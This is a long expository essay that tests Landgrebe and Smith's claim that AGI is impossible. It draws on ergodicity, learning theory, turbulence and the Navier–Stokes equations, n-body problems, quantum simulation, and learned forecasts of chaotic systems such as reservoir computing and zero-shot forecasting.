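The two-coin example generalises to other stationary processes, but not to all processes. A process is stationary if its statistics are the same whenever an observer starts watching. The two-coin process is stationary, since the chance of three heads in a row is the same at the start as after a million flips. According to the ergodic decomposition theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, the phase space of every size-preserving system divides into parts on which the system is ergodic. Every stationary non-ergodic process is therefore a mixture of ergodic processes, like the pair of coins, although the mixture may contain infinitely many.

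Such mixtures can be harder to model than their parts. *Way More than the Sum of Their Parts*, a 2026 paper on these processes, finds that the mixture has more structure than its components combined. With the coins, for example, someone who knows which coin is in play needs no memory of past flips, but someone who doesn't must keep a running count of heads minus tails, which has no upper limit.

Neural networks can learn to do this kind of inference. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) reports experiments with networks trained on sequences from many different coins and then tested on one coin at a time. The prediction error fell as the network processed more flips, even though its weights did not change. The paper argues that training on non-ergodic sequences necessarily produces this ability to adapt to recent input, which is called in-context learning.

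Language seems to be non-ergodic in much the same way. *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* uses the example of picking a random book from a library. Hardly any book contains both "lemma", a word from mathematics, and "love", so the frequencies of such words depend on which book is picked. The paper concludes that a statistical model of language should be non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith would agree that language is non-ergodic, but here non-ergodicity helps the predictor, which can tell from a few pages whether the book is a romance or a textbook.

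### When the data shift and when they don't

The two coins also show that non-ergodicity does not imply equation (5). Suppose an engineer trains a model on 10,000 flips of the 0.8 coin and then uses it on later flips in the same history. The process is non-ergodic, but there is no distribution shift because the coin never changes. If the engineer instead uses the model in a new history, where the person picked the other coin, the shift is severe. The process is the same in both cases, so the shift depends on which histories the training and deployment data come from.

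The process becomes ergodic if, after every flip, there is one chance in a million that someone swaps the coin for the other one. In the long run, each coin is then used half the time, so the share of heads settles at 0.5 in almost every history.

In 10,000 flips, however, the chance that no swap occurs is 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. The engineer will nearly always see only one coin, say the 0.8 coin, and will build a model that does well on both training and test data. When the swap comes, the model still gives heads a probability of 0.8, while four flips out of five land tails. Birkhoff's theorem applies to this process, but only in the long run, and 10,000 flips is not long enough. A longer sample won't always help, since the swap could be rarer still. *Some limits to nonparametric estimation for ergodic processes* (2011) points out that averages in ergodic processes have no universal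 rate of convergence.

A sample of 10,000 flips can hardly ever distinguish the process with rare swaps from the one with none, even though only the first is ergodic. Ergodicity depends on how a process behaves over infinite time, but an engineer has a finite sample and uses the model for a finite period.

| | Later data resemble the training data | Later data differ from the training data |
|---|---|---|
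| Ergodic process | One bent coin, the same in every history | Two coins with very rare swaps, when a swap comes after training |
| Non-ergodic process | Two coins, one kept for ever, with training and use in the same history | Two coins, one kept for ever, with use in a new history |

Non-ergodicity therefore does not imply distribution shift, or vice versa. Landgrebe and Smith mistakenly treat distribution shift as a consequence of non-ergodicity when they state equation (5).

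Landgrebe and Smith could avoid this problem by relying on the other kind of non-ergodicity in their definition, in which the average over a single history never settles. Birkhoff's theorem rules this out for stationary processes, so it can happen only where the statistics change over time. They think human life is like this, which is a reasonable view. But their argument would then depend on the changing statistics.

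### Learning without a fixed distribution

Much of learning theory deals with data that don't come independently from one fixed distribution. Some of it assumes no distribution at all. Suppose a program has the advice of 100 forecasters and must make 10,000 yes-or-no predictions. It begins by giving every forecaster the same weight and picks whose advice to follow at random, in proportion to the weights. After each round it reduces the weight of those who were wrong. Theorists call the program's extra errors, compared with those of the best single forecaster, its regret. With a suitable rate of reduction, the expected regret is at most

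√(½ × 10,000 × ln 100) ≈ 152

or about 1.5 errors per hundred predictions. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi present this bound and many others in their textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006). It holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, including one from a non-ergodic process or from no random process at all.

Such a bound is weak in that it only limits how much worse the program does than the best available forecaster. If that forecaster is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the program may be wrong 41.5 per cent of the time. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly object that a small regret is of little use when none of the available forecasters understands the situation.

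In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) requires the error to be small in absolute terms. A learner sees inputs x₁, x₂, … from any process, together with the correct answers to the first n of them, which are given by a fixed but unknown function. Hanneke asks for which processes a learner can bring its long-run average error to zero as n grows, whatever the function is.

The exact condition must hold for every way of dividing the possible inputs into separate regions, finitely or infinitely many. As n grows, the share of later inputs that fall into regions containing none of the first n inputs must shrink to zero. All stationary processes satisfy the condition, ergodic or not.

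Some processes can be learned even though their averages never settle. In one of Hanneke's examples, only two inputs ever occur, and they come in alternating blocks, each three times as long as the one before. If the inputs are a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, two cats might come first, then six dogs, then 18 cats, then 54 dogs. The share of cats is 25 per cent after 8 pictures, 77 per cent after 26 and 25 per cent again after 80. It never settles, so the process is non-ergodic, but a learner that has seen one labelled cat and one labelled dog will label every later picture correctly.

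A process that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on is at the other extreme. Every input is new, so remembering old inputs doesn't help a learner if the answers can be anything at all. But if the task is to say whether each number is odd or even, a learner that tries simple rules first will soon get it right. When Hanneke's condition fails, no learner can succeed on every function, but a learner may still succeed on the particular function it needs to learn.

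This comes closer than ergodicity to what Landgrebe and Smith need. They could say that in human life, as in the counting process, new kinds of situation keep arriving at an undiminished rate. They could also object that Hanneke keeps the function fixed, while the right answer to a question like "Shall we go?" changes with the context. An engineer can restore a fixed function by making the context part of the input, but then hardly any input occurs twice. Either way, the learner has to rely on similarities between situations, and the dispute is about whether there are enough of them.

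Hanneke also proves that, when the set of possible inputs is infinite, no statistical test can reliably determine from data whether a process meets the condition. So nobody, including Landgrebe and Smith, can establish by observation alone whether human life is learnable in this sense.

Nobel's *Limits to classification and regression estimation from ergodic processes* (1999) gives another negative result that counts against using ergodicity as the dividing line. It proves that no procedure can learn to predict one variable from another in every stationary ergodic process, even if the predicted variable has only two values. This doesn't contradict Hanneke's result, which assumes answers without noise, because Nobel allows the same input to have different answers on different occasions.

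A different kind of knowledge helps in such cases. *Regression estimation from an individual stable sequence* (2007) describes an earlier result that if the engineer knows a limit on how steeply the expected answer changes with the input, a single procedure works for every ergodic process within that limit. The paper itself shows how to estimate such relationships from one non-random sequence, as long as its averages are stable.

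There are also theorems about transformers, the kind of network behind most chatbots. Akman and Starosta (2026), in *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, consider stationary ergodic sources and hidden Markov sources. In a hidden Markov source, a hidden state changes by chance and affects what the observer sees. The coins with rare swaps are an example, with the coin in play as the hidden state. The theorem covers hidden Markov sources whose statistics change over time, provided that the effect of an observer's wrong initial guess about the hidden state fades as data come in. With enough context and data, and a fine enough approximation, an optimally trained transformer's error becomes as small as one likes.

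"Optimally trained" is a strong assumption, since real training may not find the best weights. Still, the result shows that changing statistics don't by themselves make a process impossible to model. In the coin example, an observer who knew both coins and the swap rate would need fewer than 20 flips, on average, to bring the odds between the two coins back to even after a swap. The engineer who had seen only one coin couldn't do this, because they wouldn't know the second coin existed.

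### Non-ergodic data in psychology and physiology

Much of psychology measures many people once, averages the results, and then draws conclusions about what happens within a single person over time. That is safe only if the variation between people matches the variation within each person. *When Average Isn't Good Enough* credits Peter Molenaar as the first to connect this problem with ergodicity.

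A made-up example shows how predicting one person's behaviour from differences between people can go wrong. Anna types 40 words a minute on average and makes 10 errors a page, while Ben types 80 words a minute and makes 4. A researcher comparing the two might conclude that typing 10 words a minute faster goes with 1.5 fewer errors a page. But if each of them makes 2 more errors a page for every 10 words a minute above their usual speed, Anna will make 12 errors when she speeds up to 50 words a minute, not the 8.5 that the comparison predicts.

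Real data show such mismatches. *Person, Population, Mechanism* summarises a 2018 study in which Aaron Fisher and colleagues compared groups with individuals in six samples. The variance was up to four times as large within individuals as in the groups. In the group data, people who felt more fear also avoided more. Within individuals, this link varied widely, and for a few people it was negative, so they seemed more likely to approach a situation when afraid.

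*Statistics is not measurement*, a 2025 paper, calls the inference from samples to individuals the "ergodic fallacy" and says that what psychologists study is non-ergodic. This supports Landgrebe and Smith as far as B3 is concerned. But the fallacy is using a model of the group to answer a question about one person, and the usual remedy is to model individuals. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* describes a study that followed 30 people individually and found that the relation between mood and cortisol, a stress hormone, differed greatly between them. A psychiatrist could use an individual model for the patient it came from, as long as the patient didn't change too much.

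Physiologists have tried something closer to taking the logarithm of Peters's wealth. In *Multifractal foundations of biomarker discovery for heart disease and stroke* (2023), Madhur Mangalam, Damian Kelty-Stephen and colleagues say that broken ergodicity is abundant in biological processes and undermines many conclusions from group studies. They suspect that it comes from interactions across many scales of time and space, and they look for measures of heartbeat variability that still allow conclusions to generalise. They favour multifractal measures, which describe how fluctuations of different sizes change with the time scale. Mangalam and Kelty-Stephen had argued in 2022 that some descriptors of this kind are ergodic even when the original measurements aren't.

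A good descriptor of heartbeat variability may help a doctor recognise heart disease without predicting the next hour of heartbeats, let alone what the patient will say. It falls far short of a model of a person, so this research doesn't refute B2. But the research shows that scientists who agree with Landgrebe and Smith about non-ergodicity treat it as a reason to change the model or the measurement, and sometimes get useful results.

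### What survives of the claim

Landgrebe and Smith are right that a low error on past data guarantees nothing about future data without some assumption that connects the two. Every positive result above relies on one, such as stationarity, a limit on novelty or a good forecaster among the hundred. They are also right that nobody has verified such an assumption for human life as a whole, and that testing a model on data from the same source as its training data can't verify it.

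Landgrebe and Smith's claim is false if it means that non-ergodic processes have no adequate models, as the gamble and the kept coin show. Their strongest remaining argument is that people keep meeting new kinds of situation, and that no amount of earlier data contains the patterns needed to deal with them. Evolutionary change and context-dependence support this argument better than non-ergodicity does. It is also an empirical claim, so no theorem about ergodicity can settle it in advance. It should be judged partly by how trained systems perform on data from after their training.

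Landgrebe and Smith's account of human intelligence makes this version harder to defend. They write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. If they are right about the brain, a physical system with a finite past can cope with this novelty, so the novelty alone can't make coping impossible. They have to find the obstacle in some difference between brains and machines.

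## Deciding whether the modelling is impossible or only beyond present mathematics

Besides non-ergodicity, Landgrebe and Smith support B2 by citing turbulence, the motion of many bodies under gravity, systems whose phase space gains and loses dimensions, and the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Some of these examples concern problems that nobody has solved, but to support B2 they must show that the problems cannot be solved.

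### Turbulence

Turbulence is the irregular, swirling motion of a fast fluid, as in smoke above a chimney. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith call it one of the simplest complex systems, and say that no model lets anyone compute its flows.

Physicists do not lack equations for it. The Navier–Stokes equations, which date from the nineteenth century, apply Newton's second law to every small portion of a fluid. For water they are

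∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −(1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ρ the density, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a moving portion of water, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that the water doesn't compress. Kerr and Oliver, in *The Ever-Elusive Blowup in the Mathematical Description of Fluids*, describe these as the equations that govern fully developed turbulence.

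Turbulent flow is hard to simulate because its eddies vary so widely in size. According to Wolfram Science's *Some Historical Notes*, capturing every eddy eventually takes a prohibitive amount of information, so people use partly empirical models instead. Andrei Kolmogorov's 1941 theory gives a rough estimate of how much detail a full simulation needs. Water moving at 1 metre per second through a pipe 10 centimetres wide has a Reynolds number (speed times width, divided by viscosity) of about 100,000. The smallest eddies are then about 100,000^(3/4), or 5,600, times narrower than the pipe, or roughly 0.02 millimetres across. A grid fine enough to show them needs about 180 billion points for a cube of water as wide as the pipe. Researchers have run simulations on larger grids than that, so faster hardware does help in this case. Landgrebe and Smith mention Kolmogorov's work only as a hope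 that was not fulfilled.

Whether the equations themselves can break down is a separate question. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could blow up, meaning become infinitely fast at some point after a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can, and its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) links to a version of the proof written for the proof-checking program Lean. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the flow that blows up as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a further paper arguing that blow-up can happen with no outside force on the fluid. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported that they had not yet released a numerical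 calculation that the paper depends on.

Blow-up is a genuine mathematical limit that a supporter of B2 might cite, but real water never reaches infinite speed. The equations fail at blow-up because they treat water as continuous when it consists of molecules, and only a very special flow leads to it. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* notes that people often use the equations to predict the weather, while the theoretical problem has no clear practical value. The proof did not make weather forecasts less accurate.

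### Missing formulas and missing answers

Landgrebe and Smith gave the n-body problem, which is to predict the motion of three or more bodies under gravity, as an example of mathematical impossibility. The problem has no "closed-form" solution, meaning no formula that combines a finite number of familiar operations. We can infer little from this about whether anyone can calculate the motion numerically.

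In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula made of arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. The equation x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 is one that cannot be solved this way, but its real solution can be approximated. The left side is −0.49 at x = 1.1 and 0.29 at x = 1.2, so a solution lies between them. Halving the interval about a dozen times, each time keeping the half where the sign changes, gives x ≈ 1.1673. Abel's theorem is permanent, but it has rarely mattered to engineers, because they can use approximations like this one.

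Numerical methods for motion also work by repetition. The algorithm for the cart on its spring took one step of a tenth of a second and put the cart at 0.96 centimetres. The exact answer is 0.980. Two steps half as long give 0.970, and ten steps of a hundredth of a second give 0.978, so the error shrinks in proportion to the length of the step. The procedure doesn't use a formula for the cart's path, so it works equally well on bodies whose paths have no formula.

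The three-body problem has an exact solution of a kind. In 1912 Karl Sundman showed that an infinite sum gives the motion at all times, as long as the system has some overall rotation. Beloriszky estimated in 1930 that astronomers would need at least 10^8,000,000 terms of the sum to match their observations. Nobody can use it in practice, and space agencies rely on approximate solutions instead. The main limit on long forecasts of many bodies is chaos, which an exact formula would not remove.

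### Phase spaces that gain and lose dimensions

In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith argued that when a system's variables and interactions keep changing, there is no coordinate space over which anyone can define a model of it. If that were right, B2 would follow for such systems without any argument about data or learning.

Suppose five rabbits live on an island. A model that records each rabbit's position on the map needs ten numbers. A birth raises this to twelve, and a death then returns it to ten. The modeller can handle this by combining a space for no rabbits, a space for one rabbit, a space for two, and so on into one larger space. The state of the island is a point in one of these component spaces, and a birth or death moves it to another. Physicists have used a construction of this kind, called Fock space, since the 1930s to model particles that appear and vanish.

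If only the number of rabbits matters, the model is a birth–death process. Let each rabbit produce young at rate λ and die at rate μ (ignoring sex, as these models often do). The probability Pₙ of having n rabbits changes as follows:

dPₙ/dt = λ(n − 1)Pₙ₋₁ + μ(n + 1)Pₙ₊₁ − (λ + μ)nPₙ

The positive terms cover the ways of reaching n, by a birth among n − 1 rabbits or a death among n + 1, and the negative term covers the ways of leaving it. With λ = 2 and μ = 1 per year, the expected number grows 2.7-fold a year, and the chance that the colony eventually dies out is (μ/λ)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3 per cent. The model allows any number of rabbits but has no variable for foxes, so it cannot represent the arrival of a fox that swims over.

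A chemical reaction network models the counts of several kinds of molecule at once. Suppose a cell holds 10 molecules of A, 8 of B and 1 of C. An A and a B can join to make a C, at a rate of 0.01 per second for each possible pair, and each C splits at a rate of 0.2 per second. Joining happens at a total rate of 10 × 8 × 0.01 = 0.8 per second, and splitting at 0.2 per second. Daniel Gillespie published an algorithm in the 1970s that simulates such a network one reaction at a time. It draws a random waiting time, which averages one second here, and picks the next reaction at random, with an 80 per cent chance of a joining. It then updates the counts and repeats.

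The chemist has to fix the molecules and reactions beforehand, but can do so with a rule instead of a list. For example, a rule that either of two units can attach to the end of any chain allows more than a million kinds of chain 20 units long, and nobody has to name them. In the 1990s Walter Fontana and Leo Buss built an artificial chemistry whose "molecules" were small programs. The programs acted on one another to produce new programs, and self-maintaining groups emerged that nobody had listed in advance.

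An agent-based model is a program that keeps a record for each individual. It can create and delete records as it runs, and add entries to them. In a simulated playground, when a child learns tag, the program might add an entry to her record for whether she is "it".

The modeller therefore still has a space to work in when the phase space changes. These models fix the rules by which new things arise, so Landgrebe and Smith could object that the programmer of the playground had to know about tag, while real children invent games that no programmer has heard of. This objection is much better than the one about coordinate spaces, since nobody has a rule that generates all future games, jokes and contracts. But it concerns what people know, and such a rule may exist even if nobody knows it.

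Whether a system gains new kinds of element also depends on the level of description. When a child invents a game, her body is still made of the same kinds of atom. Landgrebe and Smith accept that complex systems obey the laws of physics, but say that, for mathematical reasons, no one can use those laws to analyse them. A description in terms of atoms would be hopelessly large, but that is a different obstacle from having no state space in which to write it.

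### No known method and no possible method

Rapaport distinguishes two senses of the claim that complex systems cannot be modelled mathematically. The "Epistemic Cannot" means that no methods for doing so are currently known, while the "Logical Cannot" means that there can be no such methods. He charges Landgrebe and Smith with asserting the Logical Cannot but supporting it only with the Epistemic one.

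Landgrebe and Smith's own wording often suggests that the modelling is only beyond present mathematics. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they called modelling dialogue impossible "given our current mathematics". In 2021 they allowed that suitable methods may appear if mathematics and physics change fundamentally. In the book, as Rapaport points out, they expect mathematicians to discover new types of model, but then add that leaders in the field have ruled out the revolution that complex systems would require. They even remark that their opponents could use the book as a guide to the obstacles they would have to overcome, whereas nobody offers such a guide to the halting problem, which has been proved unsolvable.

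The support for B2 lacks two features of the proof about the halting problem. That proof starts from an exact definition of an algorithm, so it covers algorithms that nobody has written yet, and it derives a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists. A comparable proof of B2 would need exact definitions of every possible model and of "good enough", and a contradiction between the two. Rapaport finds no argument of this form in the book. He also notes that it lists only three types of computable logic and omits several others, including one that researchers at Landgrebe and Smith's own university had studied for some 40 years. This slip is small but awkward, because the argument depends on having considered every possibility.

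Even a proof of that kind might not show that people are impossible to model. Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops, but the question is easy to answer for many particular programs. For example, a program without loops or other repetition always stops. Similarly, a proof that no single method can model every complex system would not rule out a method that models people.

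Rapaport thinks the book comes closest to a logical argument where it claims that approximations of a complex system deviate exponentially from reality. He takes this to suggest that complete models belong to NP, a class of problems for which computers can check a proposed answer quickly. That seems to be a misreading, because the claim is about errors that grow with time, whereas NP concerns how much work a computation takes. If an error grows tenfold every two days, three more correct digits in the starting values add six days to the forecast, and the computation need not be hard. His main point still holds, because growing errors limit how far ahead a model works but don't make the model impossible.

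Landgrebe and Smith say that a mathematics of complex systems would require Feynman and Heisenberg to have been wrong when they concluded that such an advance will never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either.

Physicists' well-known remarks about turbulence also give less support to the claim of impossibility than they seem to. An article on Pocket quotes Feynman as calling turbulence the most important "unsolved problem of classical physics", but an unsolved problem may still be solvable. In his *Lectures on Physics*, Feynman wrote that his own age could not understand the qualitative content of equations such as those for flowing water, but that a future age might well find a way. Heisenberg's best-known remark on turbulence is a joke that he would ask God to explain relativity and turbulence,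 and expected an answer only about relativity. *Your Book Review* says he is "reputed" to have made it, and *Turbulence, and Fluid Mechanics in General* mentions a version that credits Horace Lamb, an expert on fluids.

OpenAI's proof shows how quickly such judgments can become outdated. The system took 88 hours to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, which suggests that a problem's long resistance to solution is weak evidence of impossibility. However, the proof provides no new way to predict a turbulent flow, so it does not refute B2.

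### Whether mathematics can describe only regularities

Landgrebe and Smith have a more general reason for expecting no breakthrough. They argue in *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics* that predictive models rely on regularities in a system's behaviour, and that most systems do not behave regularly. A new kind of mathematics would still be mathematics, so it would have the same limit.

Whether human conversation is an irregular system depends on what counts as a regularity. Nobody can predict when a given atom of iodine-131 will decay, but out of a million atoms, about 500,000 will decay in eight days, give or take a thousand or so. If statistical patterns like this count as regularities, conversation is not irregular, because it has many of them. For example, people tend to answer questions.

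There is a precise theory of sequences without patterns, which treats a sequence as irregular if no program much shorter than the sequence itself can print it. Most sequences are irregular in this sense. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten binary digits, simply because there aren't enough short programs to go round. But Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that every consistent set of axioms (of the usual computable kind) has a limit, L, such that the axioms can never prove of any particular sequence that it needs a program longer than L. So nobody could take a very long record of someone's behaviour and prove that no fairly short program would produce it. This doesn't make the record regular. It means that Landgrebe and Smith cannot turn "we see no pattern" into a proof that there is none. (An AGI would not have to reproduce any such record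 exactly in any case.)

Landgrebe and Smith add that the restriction to regularities almost certainly has a biological basis in human mathematical ability. But their definition of mathematical impossibility expressly excludes impossibility caused by shortcomings of "human brains". If the obstacle is that people lack the right kind of mathematical ability, B2 may still be true, but building the models is not mathematically impossible in Landgrebe and Smith's sense.

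It would also matter who or what does the mathematics. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. Landgrebe and Smith deny that such help would be enough, because people also design the optimisation algorithms that produce large implicit models. But what people design need not share their limits, since people who cannot multiply 20-digit numbers in their heads build machines that do it.

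### Brains, physics and simulation

*Your Book Review* raises an objection based on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle from physics. The principle builds on the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can compute anything that a person could compute by following mechanical rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended this to nature, proposing that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system.

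Deutsch's machine is a quantum computer, because an ordinary one cannot meet his strict standard. Ordinary computers can approximate quantum systems, but the obvious method soon becomes impractical as the number of particles grows. Describing the joint state of 50 particles, each with two basic states, takes 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) numbers. For 300 particles it takes about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

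Landgrebe and Smith set out the objection fairly. The brain is a finitely realisable physical system. Physical laws govern how it changes, and in quantum mechanics an isolated system changes according to

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

where H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy, including the forces between its particles, ħ is a constant of nature, and U(t) turns the state now into the state after time t. By Deutsch's principle, a quantum computer can therefore simulate the brain as precisely as anyone likes.

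Landgrebe and Smith give three replies in their October 2026 essay. One is that the principle is an unproved conjecture about physics, and that modern physics offers only very incomplete models of nature, suited mostly to artificial or idealised settings. They are right that it is a conjecture, but they are arguing for an impossibility, and an unproved principle may still be true. For this reply to support B2, they would need evidence that something in the brain breaks the principle. They offer none, and they describe themselves as strict materialists who never suggested that intelligence involves anything non-physical.

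Landgrebe and Smith's most substantial reply is that the argument takes the Hamiltonian and the initial state as given. For a brain, that would mean specifying roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and an environment that constantly exchanges energy and information with them. Landgrebe and Smith point out that nobody has such a model or could measure the starting conditions. The no-cloning theorem of 1982 supports them on one point. It shows that no process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, so nobody will ever make an exact quantum duplicate of a particular living brain.

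The general form of the Hamiltonian is better understood. Paul Dirac remarked in 1929 that physicists completely knew the laws behind most of physics and all of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. A useful simulation also doesn't always need the true initial state. A physicist who wants the pressure in a balloon can give the simulated molecules random velocities that suit the temperature, and will get the right answer. Rapaport cites the physicist Frank Wilczek for a similar point, that most of the atomic detail is worse than useless to someone flying a balloon. A brain is harder to simulate because it depends on how its molecules are arranged. Someone simulating a thinking brain would need a great deal of its structure, though probably far less than the quantum state of every particle.

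Landgrebe and Smith also say that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. It would reproduce a single history of a non-ergodic system and face the same forecasting problem. This is true, but it does not support their claim that AGI is impossible. A person also lives through a single history and has no predictive model of the whole environment. If someone connected an exact simulation of a hospital administrator's brain to cameras, microphones and a suitable body, it would deal with a flooded basement about as well as the administrator would, which would make it an AGI by the book's definition.

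### The kind of impossibility that remains

The most important point in these replies is Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody can obtain the relevant models, equations, parameters and initial conditions for a complex system. They do not claim that the system's dynamics are "uncomputable once known".

This sets AGI apart from the halting problem, which no program can solve. A program that achieves AGI may well exist, and the claim is that nobody will find it. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, had already granted that machines can partially emulate complex systems, as weather forecasts do. The remaining dispute is over how much of the model people can acquire.

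None of the book's three senses of "impossible" fits that claim well. No theorem excludes the model, so it is not mathematically impossible. Physical law forbids an exact quantum copy of a given brain, but Landgrebe and Smith cite no law against acquiring a good enough model of human abilities. The third sense, technical impossibility, depends by their own definition on the technology of the day. Their belief that this particular barrier will last for ever is a forecast, though it may be right.

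Landgrebe and Smith could still try to argue that the obstacle is mathematical, since some programs are easy to run but extremely hard to discover. The encryption standard AES is a short, public procedure that uses a secret key, and its smallest version has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. Anyone with the key can run it in an instant. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs has, as far as anyone knows, no practical way to reproduce it, however many examples they collect. If human behaviour were like that, learning from data would fail even though a suitable program existed. But cryptographers designed AES so that its outputs reveal nothing useful, and partial knowledge of the key is almost worthless, whereas a partial model of speech or movement is often useful and usually improves with more data. Researchers can measure how far that improvement goes.

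## Checking the claim against learned forecasts of chaotic systems

Chaotic systems are good for measuring how much a learner can get from data alone, because mathematicians know roughly how long a forecast can last even when the model is perfect. The weather is also a useful case because Landgrebe and Smith class it as a complex system, it has decades of records, and physicists have spent just as long building explicit models of it.

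### The forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, a small error δ in the starting state grows on average like δ × e^(λt), where t is time and λ is a number called the Lyapunov exponent. The Lyapunov time is 1/λ. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of size a, the forecast lasts for about

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(a/δ)

The standard test case is a simplified model of convection that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

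dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − 8z/3

Its λ is about 0.91, so its Lyapunov time is 1.1 time units. Suppose a forecast is useless once its error is as large as the system's range. With an initial error of one part in a thousand, the horizon is ln(1,000)/0.91, or 7.6 time units. With an initial error of one part in a million, it is 15.2, so measuring a thousand times more accurately only doubles the horizon. A forecast ten times as long as the first would need an initial error of one part in 10³⁰.

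Noise makes forecasting even harder because it keeps adding new errors. In *Position*, Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) ran the Lorenz system several times from exactly the same state. The runs soon separated with 1 per cent noise, and the researchers considered prediction beyond one Lyapunov time hopeless with 10 per cent. They advise great caution about any claim to have forecast a noisy chaotic system for longer than that.

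These limits apply to the exact course of the system, not to its long-run statistics. The Lorenz equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so in the long run x is positive half the time. A forecaster can rely on that without knowing whether x will be positive at time 100. Researchers call predicting the exact course "predicting the weather" and predicting the statistics "predicting the climate", even for systems unrelated to the atmosphere. A learner can succeed at either task and fail at the other.

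### Reservoir computing

Reservoir computing, which dates from about 2001, is a way to learn a chaotic system from measurements without knowing its equations. Herbert Jaeger and Harald Haas used it to forecast the Lorenz system in 2004. In *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents* (2017), Pathak, Lu and colleagues asked whether it could also reproduce the long-run statistics of chaotic systems.

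They began with a network of 300 nodes, each connected at random to about six others. This network is the reservoir, and nobody trains it. They fed it the values of x, y and z every 0.02 time units, for 5,000 steps. At each step, every node added up its neighbours' values and the new measurements, using fixed random weights, and squashed the total to a number between −1 and 1:

r(t + Δt) = tanh[A r(t) + W u(t)]

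Here r is the list of node values, u is the list of measurements, and A and W are the random weights. Each node's value depends on earlier values, so the reservoir keeps information about the recent past, transformed in 300 different ways.

Pathak and his colleagues then trained the network by finding the weighted sums of node values that best matched x, y and z (for z they squared half of the node values first). They found the 900 weights by linear regression, the same kind of fitting as finding the −4 for the cart on its spring. Finally, they disconnected the measurements and fed the network's output back in as its input, so that it ran by itself.

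The forecast followed the true course until about time 7, or roughly 6.4 Lyapunov times. It then diverged but still behaved like a Lorenz system, with a largest Lyapunov exponent of 0.90, compared with the true value of 0.91. But when Pathak and colleagues changed a single setting, the overall strength of the random connections, the network still made good short forecasts and then settled into a repeating cycle, a problem that testing only the short forecasts would not have revealed in advance.

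In *Model-Free Prediction of Large Spatiotemporally Chaotic Systems from Data*, Pathak, Hunt and colleagues (2018) forecast a system with many more than three variables. They used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes a flickering flame front, and tracked the front at 512 points. They divided it among 64 reservoirs, each of which also received data from the edges of its neighbours' stretches. The forecast stayed accurate for about 8 Lyapunov times. They got comparable results on a front eight times as long, whose long-run behaviour has an estimated dimension of 338.

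They also ran the true equation from the reservoirs' own, slightly wrong, starting state, and it stayed accurate only slightly longer than the reservoirs had. So knowing the equation would have helped very little, and the chaos itself was the main limit on the forecast. Later methods can exceed 8 Lyapunov times. On a shorter flame front, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Reservoir Computing* (2026) reports 11.9 Lyapunov times with a new design, up from about 2.4 with an ordinary reservoir.

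Landgrebe and Smith could fairly call these experiments the easiest case, because the data came from noise-free simulations and the rules were the same in training and testing.

### Forecasting systems that were not in the training data

A harder test is to forecast a system that the network was not trained on. The network receives a stretch of the new system's history and has to predict what comes next, with its weights unchanged.

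Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, tested Chronos on 135 chaotic systems with 20 starting points each. Chronos is a general forecasting network whose training data included about 100 billion observations but no chaotic systems of this kind. It received 512 measurements of one variable at a time, covering about 17 Lyapunov times, and its forecasts held for up to about one Lyapunov time. The larger versions of Chronos beat all but one of the networks that Zhang and Gilpin trained specially on the same short histories. In one Lorenz example the forecast lasted more than three Lyapunov times, but starting the history elsewhere could make it much worse. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) reports an average slightly above one Lyapunov time on 135 chaotic systems, with a method that needs no training.

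One Lyapunov time is much less than the reservoirs achieved, but they had all the variables and a history about five times as long.

Much of Chronos's success comes from finding an earlier stretch of data that resembles the latest measurements and roughly copying what came next. This works because an ergodic system keeps returning close to its earlier states. When Zhang and Gilpin made the systems' statistics drift, the forecasts steadily worsened, as Landgrebe and Smith would expect.

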